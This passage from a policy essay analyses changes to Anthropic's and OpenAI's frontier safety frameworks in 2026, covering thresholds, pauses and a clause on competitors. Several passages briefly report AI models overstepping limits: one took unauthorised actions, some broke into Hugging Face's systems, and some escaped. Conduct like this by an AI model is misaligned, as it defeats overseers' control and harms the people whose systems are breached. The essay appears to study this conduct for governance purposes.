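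The old exception weakens this criticism without refuting it. Anthropic could have waited until a rival crossed a threshold without protections, then used the exception and made its case to the government. Outsiders could then have checked whether the rival really lacked those protections. By changing the policy first, Anthropic avoided having to show that the exception applied.

GovAI also argued that a company facing a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly addresses this criticism. He proposes a federal law that would limit how fast AI may improve itself and provide a way to slow the whole industry, but he rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

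### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic had determined that it met its own threshold for automated AI research.

By then Anthropic had changed the definition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) compares the company's progress with two rates instead of with the years 2018 to 2024. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. A doubling counts if Anthropic observes it or expects it.

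*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through Anthropic's investor filings. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its shares began trading nine days later (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

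Anthropic might have reached the threshold earlier. In its August Risk Report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. An error of less than 2 per cent could have moved that figure past two, though the threshold also depends on whether AI caused the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

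People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to require protection from state-backed attackers once AI dramatically accelerated AI research. If Anthropic could not provide that protection, the policy implied a pause. The new policy instead requires Anthropic to carry out its planned security research and logging, assess its models' alignment, improve its own search for jailbreaks, and publish its findings for outside review.

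Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* on 19 October that it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and met its goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It compared the system with bounties run between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers. This achievement came ahead of the January 2027 target, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result.

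Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish more. Outsiders can't fully check the decision because Anthropic redacted forecasts for its future models from METR's assessment. Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

The announcement fits the claim that companies are more honest about crossing a threshold when crossing it is less burdensome. Anthropic made this threshold much less burdensome to cross in February and had declared it crossed by November. But it made the declaration in a prospectus, where hiding an important fact could lead to shareholder lawsuits. It may have disclosed the acceleration for that reason alone.

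The threshold is also close to Anthropic's commercial goal. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a business plan built on AI that improves AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A promise to stop at that threshold would have conflicted with the plan Anthropic was asking investors to fund.

### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic did pause some work after dropping its promise. It stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had since resumed most of the affected work under new safeguards.

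On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing a model's public release by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said this was because the classifiers for blocking misuse did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The company might extend the delay in January, and it will experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train their successors.

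These decisions show that a company can accept a costly delay without a written promise to pause, but not that the old promise was unnecessary. Six weeks is short compared with the years of delay that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, and OpenAI was also pausing some of its training in August. A longer delay while rivals release better models would be a harder test. Amodei hopes the November delay will encourage other companies to support a wider slowdown, but according to Johnson, he also suggested that Anthropic would not stand still while competitors passed it.

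### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI added its own exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that risk area. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

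The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less if an attacker can use another. But if OpenAI loosens its safeguards, the total risk can rise even if it stays stricter than a careless rival. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting dangerous help from the rival's model and a 5 per cent chance with OpenAI's. If the attacker tries both and the chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or 33.5 per cent. If OpenAI's figure rises to 20 per cent, still below the rival's, the attacker's overall chance rises to 44 per cent.

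Most of the protection therefore comes from the requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI would have to decide whether an increase of 10.5 percentage points was meaningful. It could also face pressure to repeat the process. If a third company used the same clause to loosen its safeguards almost to the careless rival's level, that rival would in effect have set the standard for all three.

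The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is the easiest part of the clause for outsiders to check. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment. That is mildly encouraging, although a company that can rewrite its whole framework may never need the clause.

### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's framework faced a difficult test in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model and was slowing it down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the company's models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems.

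The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which applied the company's framework and assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI maintained that the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A company can leave its framework unchanged while moving or losing the specialists who carry it out, and people who read only the framework would not notice. Publishing staff numbers and reporting lines would help settle such disputes.

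On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it applied the existing version to Astra. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. It released the model two days later with the stronger safeguards the framework required.

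This is evidence against a strong form of the claim about burdensome thresholds. OpenAI had paused training and restricted Astra's most advanced abilities, yet it still declared that the model had reached the highest level in its framework. But the delay was a matter of weeks, and the company believed it could build adequate safeguards in that time. Denial would also have been awkward so soon after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's old policy might have required security that nobody knew how to provide, which would have created a much stronger temptation to deny that a model had crossed a threshold.

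Competition may still have affected the timing. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the day OpenAI announced Astra's designation, so a longer delay by OpenAI would have given Anthropic more time alone on the market. The published dates cannot show whether this influenced anyone. Records of when OpenAI's staff judged the safeguards ready, and of any objections, would be better evidence.

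OpenAI does not appear to have released the rewritten framework by early December. Its November account of its safeguards describes the company's practices and does not replace the framework. The new text could be stricter, since OpenAI has argued that developers should document safety before they continue large training runs, or it could give the company more discretion. How the new text treats the April 2025 clause will be one of its most informative details.

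### Whether weaker terms have spread

The exceptions for competitors are the most likely example of a weaker term spreading from one company to another. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted a similar one six months later. But METR had recommended such exceptions to all developers in 2023, so both companies may have taken the idea from METR. OpenAI's version is also stricter in one respect, because it requires the company to stay more protective than the careless rival.

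Anthropic's 2026 rewrite cannot have caused some of the changes that look like imitation, because they happened in 2025. That year, Google DeepMind removed its example of a doubled rate of progress, and xAI weakened its promise to notify the police. In July 2026, reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause, but that does not show who influenced whom.

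No developer appears to have cited Anthropic's rewrite or OpenAI's clause as its reason for loosening a framework. This is only weak evidence that the looser terms have not spread, because a company has little to gain from announcing that it lowered its standards to match a rival. A closer check would compare each framework before and after February 2026 and look for Anthropic's distinctive split between company plans and industry recommendations.

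The argument about collective action may have spread more widely than any particular clause. OpenAI now also wants developers to act together to slow the frontier, along with government measures that change their incentives. Both companies had dealt with escaped models that summer, so they could have reached this position separately. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a danger in a leading company setting the example, because Anthropic draws other developers into the race for more powerful AI as well as into its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

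Two cases can disprove some general claims. Anthropic withdrew a prominent promise before a rival had forced it to choose, so publication alone does not make a promise last. Anthropic later delayed models even though it had dropped that promise, and OpenAI admitted to reaching a threshold that had slowed it down.

These two cases can't show how often developers behave in these ways. Both companies are rich, closely watched and among the leading developers, and they attract attention partly because they changed their frameworks. No one can observe how long Anthropic would have paused under its old policy. Its decision in January will give some new evidence, especially if the classifiers are still inadequate and a competitor has released a better model by then.
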